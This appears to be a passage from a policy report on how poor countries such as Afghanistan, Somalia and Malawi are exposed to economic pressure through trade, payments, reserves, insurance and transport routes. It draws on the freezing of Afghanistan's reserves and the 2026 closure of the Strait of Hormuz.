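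The trade balance is even less useful. The country with the surplus is the stronger side in 54 percent of pairs, which is little better than chance.

The estimates of which side in a pair is stronger are more reliable than the estimates of how much each would lose. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied their assumptions, the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99 percent of pairs, but the losses rose almost in proportion to the share of displaced trade that finds no new partner. They set that share at 30 percent for every country. A landlocked country with one railway and a handful of suppliers might be unable to replace 60 percent of its displaced trade, which would make its losses roughly double the published ones.

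### What the two measures miss

The two models can produce very different estimates for the same break. Clayton and colleagues estimate American power over Canada at 11.7 log points of profit, or about 2.3 percent of income. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate Canada's loss at 9.3 percent of activity.

Much of the gap comes from timing. The higher figure is for the short run, when Canadian producers have only their existing partners, and the lower one is for the medium run, after they have rearranged their purchases as well as they can. The higher figure also includes the loss of American customers, while the lower one counts only what the United States sells to Canada. The two figures are also percentages of different quantities in different years.

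An assessor should therefore report separate figures for the first months and for later years, because an average of the two would describe neither period.

Export losses matter especially to countries that sell a few crops or minerals. If the leading power closed its market to a coffee-growing country but kept selling it everything it needed, the formula of Clayton and colleagues would show no loss. The simulated breaks are a better guide for such a country, but the published simulations cut off one partner at a time, so they do not show what a coalition could do.

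Both models undervalue medicines. Bhattathiripad and Veetil measure lost production, and in their model a family's purchase of imported insulin supports no production at home. The model therefore counts almost no loss when the insulin is cut off, even though this could kill someone. In the simpler formula, insulin is a tiny part of a bundle of goods whose suppliers are fairly easy to replace. An assessor has to examine medicines separately and count the harm in lives as well as money.

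Neither model shows how a blocked bank transfer can stop a purchase from a willing seller in a third country, which is one of the main dangers of a payment cut-off. Both also leave out military protection, aid grants and remittances. Trade tables record the wheat that an aid agency ships to a country, but not that the country could not have paid for it. A state that lives on aid and relies on a foreign army could look quite independent by either measure.

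### Countries missing from the tables

Both models rely on input-output tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics. *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026) lists 80 economies and combines about 120 others into a "Rest of the World". Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic are not among the 80.

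Even the figures for a country on the list may rest on very little data. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Myanmar, the OECD statisticians found no national input-output table, or the supply and use tables from which one can be built, for any year from 1995 to 2022. For Nigeria they found only one year, 2010. Where these tables are missing, they start from the average structure of other countries' production and adjust it to fit the national accounts (Yamano and Webb, *Expanding the geographical coverage of OECD's TiVA database*, 2023). The Congolese loss of 8.9 percent therefore combines trade statistics with an estimate, based partly on other countries, of how Congolese industries supply one another. This makes the estimate of how far the damage would spread inside the country much less reliable than the figures for copper sales to China.

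Figures on trade in services are even worse. Clayton and colleagues warn that small countries may not collect them at all. When they used only the figures governments had reported, without filling in the gaps, their measure of American power rose substantially. When the leader's share is close to 100%, an error of a few percentage points in that share can change the result a great deal.

Where the OECD has no table, an assessor can try two wider databases that Yamano and Webb mention. GTAP 11 covers 141 countries and Eora covers 189, and both include Afghanistan and the Central African Republic. An assessor should treat these figures as estimates too, because neither database can include survey data that a country never collected. Trade in goods is easier to reconstruct. If a country does not report its imports, its partners usually report their exports to it.

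An assessor can also apply the formula by hand, since it needs few figures about the country. The central bank should know which foreign banks handle its payments, and partners' export records show who supplies its goods. For any missing figures, Clayton and colleagues give averages across countries. On average, foreign suppliers provide 17 percent of finance and 21 percent of goods, and the American coalition controls 78 percent of the foreign finance and 54 percent of the foreign goods. With these figures, the formula gives losses from finance of about 1.4 percent of income and losses from goods of about 2.2 percent. The averages come only from countries with usable data, so they are a last resort for a very poor country.

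For a country with almost no statistics, a list of its essential imports is probably more useful than any model. For each item, the assessor records who supplies it, how many weeks of stock the country holds, how long a replacement would take to arrive and how much more it would cost. The country in the earlier example could replace its diesel at a price a fifth higher after a two-month shortage. If it spends 3 percent of its income on diesel, the higher price would cost it 0.6 percent of income a year. If the shortage also stopped a tenth of the economy for those two months, the country would lose another 1.7 percent of a year's income. The total would be about 2.3 percent in the first year and 0.6 percent in each later year. Keeping two months of diesel in storage would prevent most of the first year's loss.

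## Financial links

The diesel estimate depends on a bank carrying the payment to the new supplier. Imports depend on banks even in a cash economy, though people there seldom notice because they buy imported flour with local banknotes. Few foreign mills want those banknotes, so someone has to exchange them for dollars or another currency that the mill accepts. The dollars are usually held in a bank abroad, where a foreign government can freeze or seize them.

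### How an import payment travels

Suppose an importer owes $200,000 to a flour mill in Kazakhstan. The importer's bank has no branch abroad, so it keeps dollars in an account at a larger foreign bank, called its correspondent, and asks the correspondent to pay customers' bills from that account. If the mill's bank also has an account there, the correspondent lowers the importer's bank's balance by $200,000 and raises the mill's bank's balance by the same amount.

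| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The importer pays in local currency and buys $200,000 from the local bank | The central bank, if it rations dollars, or a foreign government that has frozen its reserves |
| 2 | The local bank sends its correspondent a payment instruction, usually over SWIFT | SWIFT, under orders from governments with authority over it |
| 3 | The correspondent checks the names against sanctions lists and debits the local bank's account | The correspondent, or the government that regulates it |
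| 4 | If the mill's bank uses a different correspondent, the dollars pass between the two, normally through New York | The United States |
| 5 | The mill's bank credits the mill | That bank or its government |
| 6 | The mill ships the flour | The mill, if it doubts that the next payment will arrive |

The correspondent bank is often the link most likely to fail, because it can refuse business without being ordered to. A small bank in a poor country earns its correspondent little in fees, while a single payment that reaches a sanctioned person can lead to a huge fine. Some correspondents therefore close such accounts, a practice bankers call de-risking. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew.

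Changing banks or currencies gives a country only limited protection from American sanctions. A Turkish correspondent bank is outside American jurisdiction, but it needs dollar accounts in New York for its own business, so it has good reason to respect the sanctions. A local bank that uses it is therefore still exposed to them. Paying in euros avoids New York but relies on the euro area, which belongs to the American coalition. An assessor should ask each local bank which correspondents it uses and where those correspondents hold their own dollars. If three correspondents all depend on the same New York bank, the country has only one independent route for dollar payments.

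### What a foreign government can cut overnight

Reserves, correspondent accounts, remittances, aid and debt expose a country in different ways. The Afghan aid and remittance figures below are the World Bank's (2025) projections for 2025. The import and debt repayment figures come from its *Afghanistan Economic Monitor* (2026), whose figures imply a GDP of about $22 billion.

| Exposure | Afghanistan | How fast a foreign government can cut it |
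|---|---|---|
| Reserves held abroad | Nearly $9 billion in 2021, or about eight months of imports at the January 2026 rate | Overnight |
| Correspondent accounts | Few banks abroad have been willing to deal with Afghan ones since 2021 | A single payment at once, a whole account within days or weeks |
| Remittances | 12.9 percent of GDP, down from 15.5 percent a year earlier | Bank transfers within days, the earnings behind them more slowly |
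| Aid | 11.9 percent of GDP, down from 14.0 percent | New money overnight, deliveries as stocks run out |
| Foreign debt | All loan repayments are about 0.3 percent of government spending | Slowly |

A central bank keeps reserves abroad so that it can supply dollars when exports bring in too few. These reserves are easy to freeze because they sit in a handful of accounts, and the host government may be able to freeze them with a single order. An assessor should record which country holds the reserves as well as their size.

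Remittances depend on a payment route as well as on relatives with jobs abroad. Merchants Bank of California handled much of the money that transfer companies sent from the United States to Somalia. In February 2015 it closed those companies' accounts after a regulator faulted its controls against money laundering. Somali families faced losing a main source of income even though their relatives were still earning.

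More than two million Afghans returned from Iran and Pakistan in 2025, largely because of those governments' policies. Remittances to Afghanistan fell because returnees could no longer send home money earned abroad. Tajikistan, where remittances have recently been worth more than a third of GDP, similarly depends on Russia admitting its workers. The state that hosts a country's migrant workers may therefore have more leverage over it than the state that runs the payment system.

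Aid can stop quickly. The United States gave 36 percent of the $10.72 billion that donors provided to Afghanistan between August 2021 and the cuts of 2025, according to SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Since April 4, 2025, it has given Afghanistan no development or humanitarian assistance apart from two education programs, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026). The remaining aid still pays for more than 40 percent of all public spending, including much of health care, but the Taliban's budget does not show this dependence because the aid bypasses it.

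Debt gives a creditor less immediate power, because the borrower already has the money, but the creditor can still refuse new loans or hold up debt relief. Low debt is therefore reassuring only if the country could still get a loan when it needed one, such as after a bad harvest. Somalia's foreign debt fell from 64 percent of GDP in 2018 to under 6 percent at the end of 2023, largely through a relief program run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. For years before that, its arrears had shut it out of normal borrowing from both. Afghanistan's tiny repayments are also a sign of isolation, since the Taliban government has almost no one to borrow from.

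### The freezing of Afghanistan's reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had nearly $9 billion abroad. More than $7 billion of it was in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to *Havlish v. Taliban / In re 9/11 Attacks / Owens v. Taliban*, an account of the litigation by the Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group. Other reserves were in Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The US Treasury quickly blocked the central bank's access to its American accounts, and European governments acted with it. American sanctions on the Taliban had been in place for years.

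President Biden formally blocked Afghanistan's reserves in the United States in February 2022 with Executive Order 14064. *Havlish v. Taliban*, a post on the international litigation blog TLB, explains that the Treasury's sanctions office then licensed $3.5 billion, half of the money held in New York, for use on behalf of the Afghan people. Later that year the United States, working with the Swiss government and Afghan economists, moved the $3.5 billion to a new foundation in Switzerland, the Fund for the Afghan People.

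The other half stayed in New York while victims of terrorism tried to claim it. Some, including relatives of people killed on September 11, 2001, had already won judgments against the Taliban. *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion* (Rahmati, 2026) puts these judgments at about $17 billion. Victims of the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa had no judgment yet and asked the courts to hold the money until they got one. On August 26, 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against both groups (Second Circuit, 2025).

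American law normally protects a foreign central bank's money from private creditors. The claimants argued that Afghanistan did not qualify as a state, or that its central bank was no longer an arm of that state. They also relied on a law that lets terrorism victims collect from the agencies of a terrorist group, and argued that the bank had become an agency of the Taliban. The majority judged the bank's status as of when the United States blocked the money, just as the American-backed government fell. A dissenting judge would have considered the Taliban's later control. TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026) reports that the full court declined to rehear the case in March 2026, with five judges dissenting.

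The victims then went to the Supreme Court with the support of 31 US states, by Rahmati's count. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *Justices Seek SG's View On $3.5B In Frozen Afghan Assets* that on November 16, 2026, the justices asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the court, for an opinion on the case. The court has not yet decided whether to hear the appeal, so the $3.5 billion remains frozen.

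The fund in Switzerland has grown through investment returns. The Lead Inspector General reports that it held more than $4.1 billion on March 31, 2026, and had spent money only on its own administration. In July, Anwar-ul-Haq Ahadi, who helps oversee the fund, valued it at $4.2 billion and said the money would stay there until conditions allowed a transfer to the central bank, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan, Uzbekistan discuss expanding transit cooperation and advancing railway projects* (2026). The Taliban's economy minister was still asking for the reserves on November 25, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026).

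The long court case shows that a government may not be able to end a freeze by giving in. Even if the Taliban met every American demand, the president might have to overcome private claims before returning the money held in New York. The United States imposed the freeze within days, and it has now lasted more than five years.

### What the freeze did to banks and imports

SIGAR's *Cash Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024) reports that foreign banks avoided dealing with Afghan banks after the Taliban takeover. They feared breaking sanctions and damaging their reputations by seeming to help the Taliban. Inside Afghanistan, banknotes ran short and the central bank limited most personal withdrawals to the equivalent of $200 a week, so an account holder with enough money in the bank could still be unable to pay a supplier.

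Afghanistan's GDP fell by at least 20 percent after the Taliban takeover. The freeze on central bank reserves was only part of the cause, although the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, traces the crisis directly to a shortage of cash that the reserves should have prevented. Before the takeover, foreign aid was worth almost $8 billion a year, nearly 40 percent of GDP, and paid for three quarters of public spending. Donors suspended much of it in the same weeks as the freeze, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two. The loss of aid probably did more damage to the economy as a whole, while the freeze did more damage to the banks.

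Governments made exceptions within months. In December 2021 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its sanctions on the Taliban. In February 2022 the US Treasury issued a broad license that allowed most ordinary dealings with Afghanistan, including the payment of taxes and import duties to Taliban-run ministries, but did not release the reserves. American licenses for humanitarian aid were still in force in mid-2026. These licenses only permit banks to make payments, and many banks still chose not to, so the loss was greater than the exemptions alone suggest.

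Trade eventually recovered. Afghanistan imported $1.1 billion of goods in January 2026, according to the World Bank. Its currency was 48 percent stronger in December 2025 than in July 2021 against a weighted average of its trading partners' currencies. Households remain very poor, and the World Bank expected GDP per person to fall by 4 percent in 2025, mainly because so many people had returned to the country. The freeze nearly broke the banking system in its first year, but Afghanistan could still import food and fuel in the fifth year.

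### Ways round the banks

Official figures do not fully explain how Afghanistan pays for these imports. Exports bring in only about $160 million a month. The World Bank projected a current account deficit of 31.9 percent of GDP in 2025, which is roughly what the country must still finance after counting exports and remittances. Subtracting all aid leaves at least a fifth of GDP, or more than $4 billion a year, with no obvious source. The government can hardly borrow to fill this gap, and foreign currency holdings were growing, so they do not explain it either. Some suppliers may give credit, and traders may smuggle some of the recorded imports on to Pakistan. The rest is probably covered by money that enters outside the banks, which suggests that informal routes can carry large sums.

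#### Cash shipments

The UN began flying dollars to Kabul in December 2021 because aid agencies could not rely on bank transfers. It hires a company to buy the notes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and another to fly them in. UN staff count them at the airport and deposit them in a private Afghan bank. SIGAR reported in January 2024 that the UN had brought in at least $2.9 billion for its own agencies and 48 other organizations. That is very roughly $120 million a month, about a ninth of what Afghanistan now spends on imports.

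The cash shipments to Afghanistan need aircraft, guards and repeated inspections. A more serious drawback is that the United States could stop them about as easily as it could stop a transfer, because the notes come from its central bank and donors pay for them. The shipments also help the government that the sanctions target, because private banks often sell the dollars to the Taliban-run central bank for local currency. SIGAR concluded in *U.S. Currency Shipments to Afghanistan* (2024) that the shipments had stabilized the economy and benefited the Taliban.

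#### Informal money transfer

In the hawala system, a worker in Dubai can give cash to a dealer, who tells a partner in Kabul to pay the worker's family. No money has to move between the dealers that day. They settle later by sending goods or cash, by matching the payment against transfers going the other way, or through a bank account in a third country.

Hawala appears to carry most Afghan remittances, which equal 12.9 percent of GDP, or almost $8 million a day. The Diplomat reports that before the 2025 shutdown one bank handled up to $50,000 a day. If that bank was typical, 20 such banks would have carried only about an eighth of the total. Hawala fees are often a few percent and rise when dealers run short of cash.

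Importers can also pay through hawala, but dealers must settle large one-way flows somewhere. For Afghanistan, that is often the United Arab Emirates, which also supplies 18 percent of the country's recorded imports. Using hawala therefore means depending on Emirati police and regulators instead of a New York bank, and the Emirati authorities have their own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Hawala also needs telephones, and The Diplomat notes that it collapsed during the shutdown.

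#### Gold

A foreign bank cannot freeze gold that a government keeps in its own vault, but storing the gold abroad removes that protection. Ajmal Ahmady, who ran Afghanistan's central bank until the Taliban takeover, said in August 2021 that the bank's reserves in New York included about $1.2 billion in gold. After the takeover, Kabul could not use that gold or the bonds held with it.

At $4,000 an ounce, a metric ton of gold is worth about $129 million, so paying for all of Afghanistan's imports would take eight to nine tons a month. Hardly any poor country could keep this up unless it mined gold. A few tons stored at home could pay for fuel and medicine for some weeks, though the sellers would expect a discount on the gold because other buyers might refuse it. Gold also earns no interest, and the country would depend on whichever trading center agreed to buy it.

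#### Chinese and regional payment systems

China has run its own system for cross-border payments in yuan since 2015, and the system has ample capacity for a small country's trade. The difficulty is getting yuan and finding sellers who want them. China supplied only 8 percent of Afghanistan's imports in the ten months to January 2026, while Iran supplied 31 percent. Large Chinese banks also do business in dollars, so they may refuse a customer under American sanctions even when the payment does not pass through New York.

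Clayton and colleagues note that India is building its own payment links. India bought about $700 million of Afghanistan's exports over the same period, 44 percent of the total. If India paid in rupees, Afghan traders could spend them easily on Indian medicine but less easily on Iranian diesel. African countries can use the Pan-African Payment and Settlement System, started in 2022, which lets a buyer and a seller each use their own currency. It reduces the need for dollars by offsetting payments against each other, but countries still have to settle the balance in hard currency.

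These systems mostly replace American control with control by China, India or a regional bank. An alternative can still be worth having, because in Clayton and colleagues' model even a small one greatly reduces the leading power's leverage. A country should test the alternative with real payments before a crisis, since a Chinese bank may turn away a new customer that the United States has just sanctioned.

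#### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. An importer could send tokens to a supplier in minutes without a correspondent bank. Only the two traders need a phone and a connection, so stablecoins could work even in a country where few people are online. The network fee may be under a dollar, but a dealer who changes local banknotes into tokens will charge more, especially if few others offer the service.

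Digital tokens can reach people whom banks will not serve. The Lead Inspector General cites the US Treasury's finding that the Afghan branch of Islamic State relies heavily on them for funds, and that its magazine prints codes linked to digital wallets. This is little evidence of whether tokens could pay for imports on a national scale, such as a country's flour. The main dollar stablecoins also have a central issuer that can freeze the tokens in a given wallet, and American law now requires the issuers it regulates to be able to do so. A government that moved its reserves from a New York account into such tokens would keep most of its exposure to having them frozen. Tokens with no issuer, such as bitcoin, avoid this risk, but their price can rise or fall by 10% in a week.

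### AI in payment screening

Banks use software to compare the names in payments with sanctions lists. The software flags many innocent people, especially those whose names are common and have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, as many Afghan and Somali names do. An employee then has to check each match, which can cost more than the bank earns on a small transfer.

Machine learning can reduce this work. HSBC and Google said in 2023 that Google's system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity at the bank as the previous system, with about 60 percent fewer alerts. However, the system looks for patterns of money laundering, which is a different task from matching names. Results from a global bank also may not carry over to payments into a country with poor records.

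AI can also help a government monitor how companies respond to its pressure. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search analysts' reports and company earnings calls for signs of economic coercion, including threats that were never carried out. They could identify the company, the kind of pressure and the response in near real time, and found that Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. A sanctions office could use the same method to look for firms that don't comply. It would learn less about hawala dealers because they don't hold earnings calls, though it might find them through the bank accounts they use to settle.

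Better screening could spare ordinary people some of the harm from sanctions. If a bank can tell a flour importer from a front company, a government can block the front company and let the flour through. Sanctions would then cause less hunger and draw fewer complaints from allies, which would make them easier to keep up. A poor country's leaders could therefore come under more lasting pressure.

Cheaper screening may not persuade correspondent banks to return. Suppose a correspondent earns $50,000 a year from a small foreign bank and spends $40,000 checking its payments. It also estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine, which works out to an average cost of $100,000 a year. If AI made the checks free, the account would still lose $50,000 a year on average. The correspondent would keep it only if AI also more than halved the chance of a fine, or if regulators promised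 not to punish honest mistakes by banks that had used a good system. If regulators instead made AI screening a minimum standard, a correspondent would have one more reason to close the account of a small bank in Mogadishu that could not afford it.

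## Supplies and transport

A fuel supplier that has been paid still needs diesel to sell and a ship to carry it. A second supplier may not help if it buys from the same factory as the first or ships through the same strait. An assessor therefore has to trace where the seller gets each essential good and how that good reaches the border.

### Listing the essential goods

An import belongs on the list if the country cannot make it and if losing it for a few months would kill people, leave them hungry or stop a basic service. Price is a poor guide to which imports qualify, because the lack of a $20 rubber seal can stop a village's only pump. Customs officials may record that seal with bicycle parts, so an assessor should read customs records but also ask pharmacists, millers and pump mechanics what they would run out of first.

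| Good | How long would stocks last? | Who could supply it? | Who controls the step before the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel and petrol | Usually weeks | Refineries in the Gulf, India, Singapore and elsewhere | Crude oil producers |
| Fertilizer | Until the next planting | Gulf states, Russia, China and Morocco, among others | Natural gas producers, for nitrogen fertilizer |
| Grain | Months after a harvest, much less before one | Many exporters | Whoever sells those exporters fuel and fertilizer |
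| Insulin | Weeks or months, if the refrigerators work | Mainly one Danish, one American and one French company | Mostly the same companies |
| Generic medicines | Months, until they expire | For many poor countries, mainly India | China, which sells Indian factories most of their imported ingredients |
| Vehicle and pump parts | Until the next breakdown | The original maker, or firms that copy its parts | Makers of bearings, special steels and electronics |

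Stocks need to last until a replacement arrives. In March 2026 an oil shipment failed to reach Mauritius, leaving the island with 21 days of stock, according to Capital FM's *South Sudan and Mauritius impose electricity curbs* (2026). That gave the government time to buy replacement fuel in Singapore at a higher price, which was due on April 1, before the stock would have run out.

South Sudan has some of East Africa's largest oil reserves, but they were little help because it could not refine enough of its own oil. It exports most of its crude and imports refined fuel, and it generates 96 percent of its electricity from oil. That same month the power company in Juba, the capital, began rationing electricity.

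Counting suppliers can overstate how secure a country's supply of medicines is. If five Indian companies all buy an antibiotic's active ingredient from China, a country that can buy from any of them is protected against a fire at one of their factories, but not against a halt in Chinese exports. Control of the insulin supply lies mostly within the American coalition. Smaller manufacturers in India and China also sell insulin, but a patient who switches products may need a different dose.

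### Indirect exposure

A country can depend through its suppliers on a power it barely trades with. Suppose it buys 5 percent of its diesel from the leading power and 60 percent from a neighbor, and a quarter of the neighbor's output needs inputs from the leader, such as crude oil or refinery chemicals. The other 35 percent comes from suppliers with no link to the leader. If the leader cut off both countries, the first would lose

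$$0.05+0.60\times0.25=0.20$$

or 20 percent of its diesel. Three quarters of that is indirect exposure, which the country's own trade figures with the leader would not show.

The calculation assumes that the neighbor cannot replace the leader's inputs and spreads the shortage evenly among its customers. If the neighbor could replace half the inputs, the total would fall to 12.5 percent. If it normally exported half its diesel and supplied its own people first, its exports would drop by half instead of a quarter, and the total would rise to 35 percent.

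The quarter is a share of the neighbor's output, which can differ greatly from the leader's share of the neighbor's costs. Losing a chemical that accounts for 1 percent of a refinery's costs can shut down the whole refinery if there is no substitute.

An assessor can add further steps with the formula

$$E_i=d_i+\sum_j s_{ij}E_j$$

Here $E_i$ is the share of country $i$'s supply that would stop, $d_i$ is the share that needs something directly from the leader, and $s_{ij}$ is the share that needs something from country $j$. The shares must not overlap. Suppose another 40 percent of the neighbor's diesel uses crude from a third country, and a tenth of that crude needs the leader's drilling equipment. The neighbor's exposure rises from 25 to 29 percent, and the first country's from 20 to 22.4 percent. Each extra step along the supply chain usually adds less than the one before, because its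 effect is multiplied by another fraction. Tracing two or three steps is often enough, unless the next step leads to an input that nobody can replace.

If a country has good trade data, an assessor can use a full model to trace all these links at once. The assessor could use Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model to test the effects of a break with a whole coalition.

The leader might also press the neighbor to stop selling the country any diesel. If the neighbor agreed, the loss would be 65 percent instead of 20. An assessor should report both figures and say how likely the neighbor is to agree.

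### A shipment to a landlocked country

A landlocked country depends on several other states for transport, even when it has a choice of suppliers. Malawi, in southeastern Africa, imports its fuel through neighboring countries. A cargo of diesel from the Gulf has to get past the following points.

| Stage | What could stop the cargo | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Sea lane | Attacks, mines or a blockade | At the Strait of Hormuz, Iran and the US Navy |
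| Insurer | Refusal to cover the ship | Mostly companies in the American coalition |
| Port | Refusal to unload, or a lack of storage | Mozambique or Tanzania, and the companies that run the terminals |
| Transit state | A closed road or railway, or a shortage of trucks | Mozambique, Tanzania or Zambia |
| Border | A closed crossing or a customs failure | Malawi and the neighbor |

China also has some control over transport in the region. It built the railway from Dar es Salaam to Zambia in the 1970s, and a Chinese state company has won a concession to rebuild and run it.

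#### Insurance

Shipowners insure themselves against spills, collisions and injuries to crew mainly through the 12 mutual associations of the International Group of Protection and Indemnity (P&I) Clubs, which together cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs operate mostly from Britain, Scandinavia, Luxembourg, Japan and the United States. Many ports turn away ships without this kind of insurance.

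The American coalition has already used this control. In December 2022 its main members barred their insurers from covering Russian oil sold above a set price. Russia kept shipping much of its oil in older tankers covered by other insurers. A small importer could not assemble such a fleet, but it might hire a ship from one. The coalition could therefore make an ordinary cargo much harder to ship, but it could not be sure of stopping it.

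Ships entering a war zone need extra insurance. *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts the typical price before the crisis at 0.25 percent of the ship's value per voyage, or $250,000 for a $100 million tanker. A tanker of that class carries about two million barrels, so if the price quadrupled, the extra $750,000 would add less than 40 cents a barrel.

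Prices may have risen much higher since then. In November a US official put the insurance for a single transit at $64 million, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026). For the same tanker, that would be $32 a barrel, enough to make many cargoes unprofitable. But the figure comes from one official's remark and may describe an extreme case.

#### Transit states

Landlocked states have a right of transit under international law, but they have to agree the terms with their neighbors, and a neighbor can close its border anyway. Pakistan closed its main crossings with Afghanistan to trade in October 2025, after border clashes, and they stayed shut into 2026. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had to use other routes. Its deliveries took up to 75 days instead of 10, and its transport costs outside Afghanistan rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.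 These figures come from WFP's *Food security under pressure* (2026), as summarized in Raja's *UN: Hormuz crisis fueling price surge, pushing millions into hunger* (2026). A month of supplies in a warehouse would last through a ten-day delivery, but if the delivery took 75 days, the warehouse would be empty for more than six weeks.

The Gulf war and the Pakistani border both contributed to these delays, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The Afghan case still shows that a neighbor with no lead in AI can greatly harm a landlocked country.

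#### Satellite navigation and aircraft parts

Satellite navigation gives the leading power limited leverage. The United States runs GPS, but China, Russia and the European Union have their own global systems, and many modern receivers can use several. To deny satellite navigation to one country, the United States would probably have to jam the signals from all these systems there. Jamming would be a military act and could disrupt ships and aircraft in neighboring states, but it would have little effect on truck drivers who know their routes.

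Aircraft parts give a supplier country stronger control. Most airliners come from Boeing or Airbus, and American export rules also cover many foreign aircraft that contain American parts. Even China's C919 airliner uses engines from an American-French joint venture, and in 2025 the United States briefly suspended exports of those engines to the plane's maker. Iran has kept old Western airliners flying for decades by smuggling parts and stripping other aircraft, so a country that was cut off could keep some planes flying for years, at a growing risk to passengers.

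A country with little aviation may still depend on a few flights. In Somalia, the UN's humanitarian air service is the only safe way for aid workers to reach some areas.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The largest recent test of these links began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman, to what it called hostile shipping. Before the war, the strait carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a third of its seaborne fertilizer. By early March, the number of ships passing through had fallen by 97 percent, according to UNCTAD.

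The United States blockaded Iran in April and began escorting merchant ships in May. According to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*, an agreement in June promised safe passage for 60 days, but tensions rose again and the blockade resumed in July. Traffic was still far below normal in early December.

#### Fuel

The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts that Brent crude, the usual benchmark for oil, will average $91 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. Pump prices rose much more than that in some poor countries. In the table below, the figures for Somalia, Sudan and Myanmar come from Mercy Corps' *War in the Middle East Is Driving Hunger Far Beyond the Frontlines*, and the figure for Zimbabwe comes from Capital FM.

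| Country | Change in 2026 | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | Fuel prices more than doubled | Cuts in aid |
| Myanmar | Diesel rose 160 percent after the war began | Civil war |
| Sudan | Gasoline in Khartoum rose 66 percent in one week in April | Civil war |
| Zimbabwe | Fuel rose 40 percent in less than a month | The government planned to cut fuel taxes |

During a fuel shortage in Malawi, truck drivers queued for days and could not get fertilizer to farms or crops to markets, Africanews' *Fuel crisis threatens to bring Malawi to a standstill* (2026) reported in May. The country uses about two million liters of fuel a day, which costs $49 million a month. In October the energy minister announced that the government had obtained more than 23 million liters, according to The Citizen's *Malawi's fuel shortages, record prices deepen economic crisis*. That is less than 12 days'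 supply, and nearly half of it had not yet arrived.

#### Fertilizer

The price of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertilizer, rose 85 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, according to Mercy Corps. Some of the poorest countries were heavily exposed because they relied on fertilizer from the Gulf. In 2024 the Gulf supplied 54 percent of Sudan's seaborne fertilizer imports, 31 percent of Tanzania's and 30 percent of Somalia's, according to UNCTAD. Australia got a similar share from the Gulf, 32 percent, but its farmers could afford to pay far more for a replacement.

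Malawi gets almost 60 percent of its imported nitrogen fertilizer from the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Africa’s Farmers Brace for Food Crisis as Hormuz Fertilizer Flows Collapse* quotes a manager at the commodities trader ETG, who said that some of the company's cargoes had been canceled and others diverted. China, the second great power, was also curbing exports to protect its farmers, which made it less useful as an alternative supplier just when Malawi needed one.

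According to the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026), the bank's fertilizer price index fell 22 percent in the third quarter and by October had lost all its gains since the strait closed. The strait was still largely shut, so buyers and sellers evidently adjusted a good deal within eight months.

Farmers cannot always wait that long, because a farmer who plants without fertilizer in April gets a smaller harvest even if the price falls by October. Zeine Zeidane, who heads the IMF's African department, described this delay to Xiong (2026) in *IMF official warns of exacerbated food insecurity in sub-Saharan Africa*. Malawi's main planting season starts late in the year, so its farmers could in principle benefit from the lower price if trucks had the diesel to deliver the fertilizer in time.

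#### Food

The World Bank expects world food prices to rise about 10 percent in 2026. It attributes the rise to costlier fuel and fertilizer, attacks on grain ships in the Black Sea, and El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that damages harvests in many regions. The figure therefore does not by itself show how much of the increase is due to Hormuz.

The most alarming estimate of hunger is a projection published by WFP in March. *Projected increase in acute food insecurity due to the Middle East conflict* (2026) estimated that oil at $100 a barrel would push another 45 million people into acute hunger if the conflict continued past June, in addition to the 318 million already affected. An earlier version of the model, made for the war in Ukraine, projected an increase of 47 million hungry people, and the actual increase in 2022 was 62 million. This supports the general scale of the model's estimates,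 though other causes contributed to the 2022 increase.

The 2026 projection is harder to check. Arab News' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026) put the number of acutely hungry people at 266 million in November, which is below the March starting point. This lower figure does not support the projection, but it does not refute it either, because the two counts may cover different countries or use different definitions.

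African economies as a whole did better than many people feared. *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF forecast growth of 4.5 percent for 2026, slightly above its earlier estimate, and that Zeidane judged that these economies had weathered the energy crisis fairly well. This is good evidence against a general collapse. But the average includes oil exporters, which gain from high prices, so it shows little about a landlocked importer like Malawi.

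### Price shocks and deliberate denial

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurt Malawi without being aimed at it. Malawi could still legally buy fuel from any seller, but it had to compete with richer buyers for a smaller world supply. If a leading power deliberately cut Malawi off, fuel would be plentiful on the world market at ordinary prices, but Malawi would struggle to find a seller, a bank and a shipping company willing to defy that power.

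The losses from the 2026 Hormuz disruption could overstate or understate the losses from a deliberate cut-off. In an ordinary year, other suppliers would have fuel to spare, so a cut-off could do less damage. But a government imposing one could also threaten the companies that sell to Malawi, which no government was doing in 2026.

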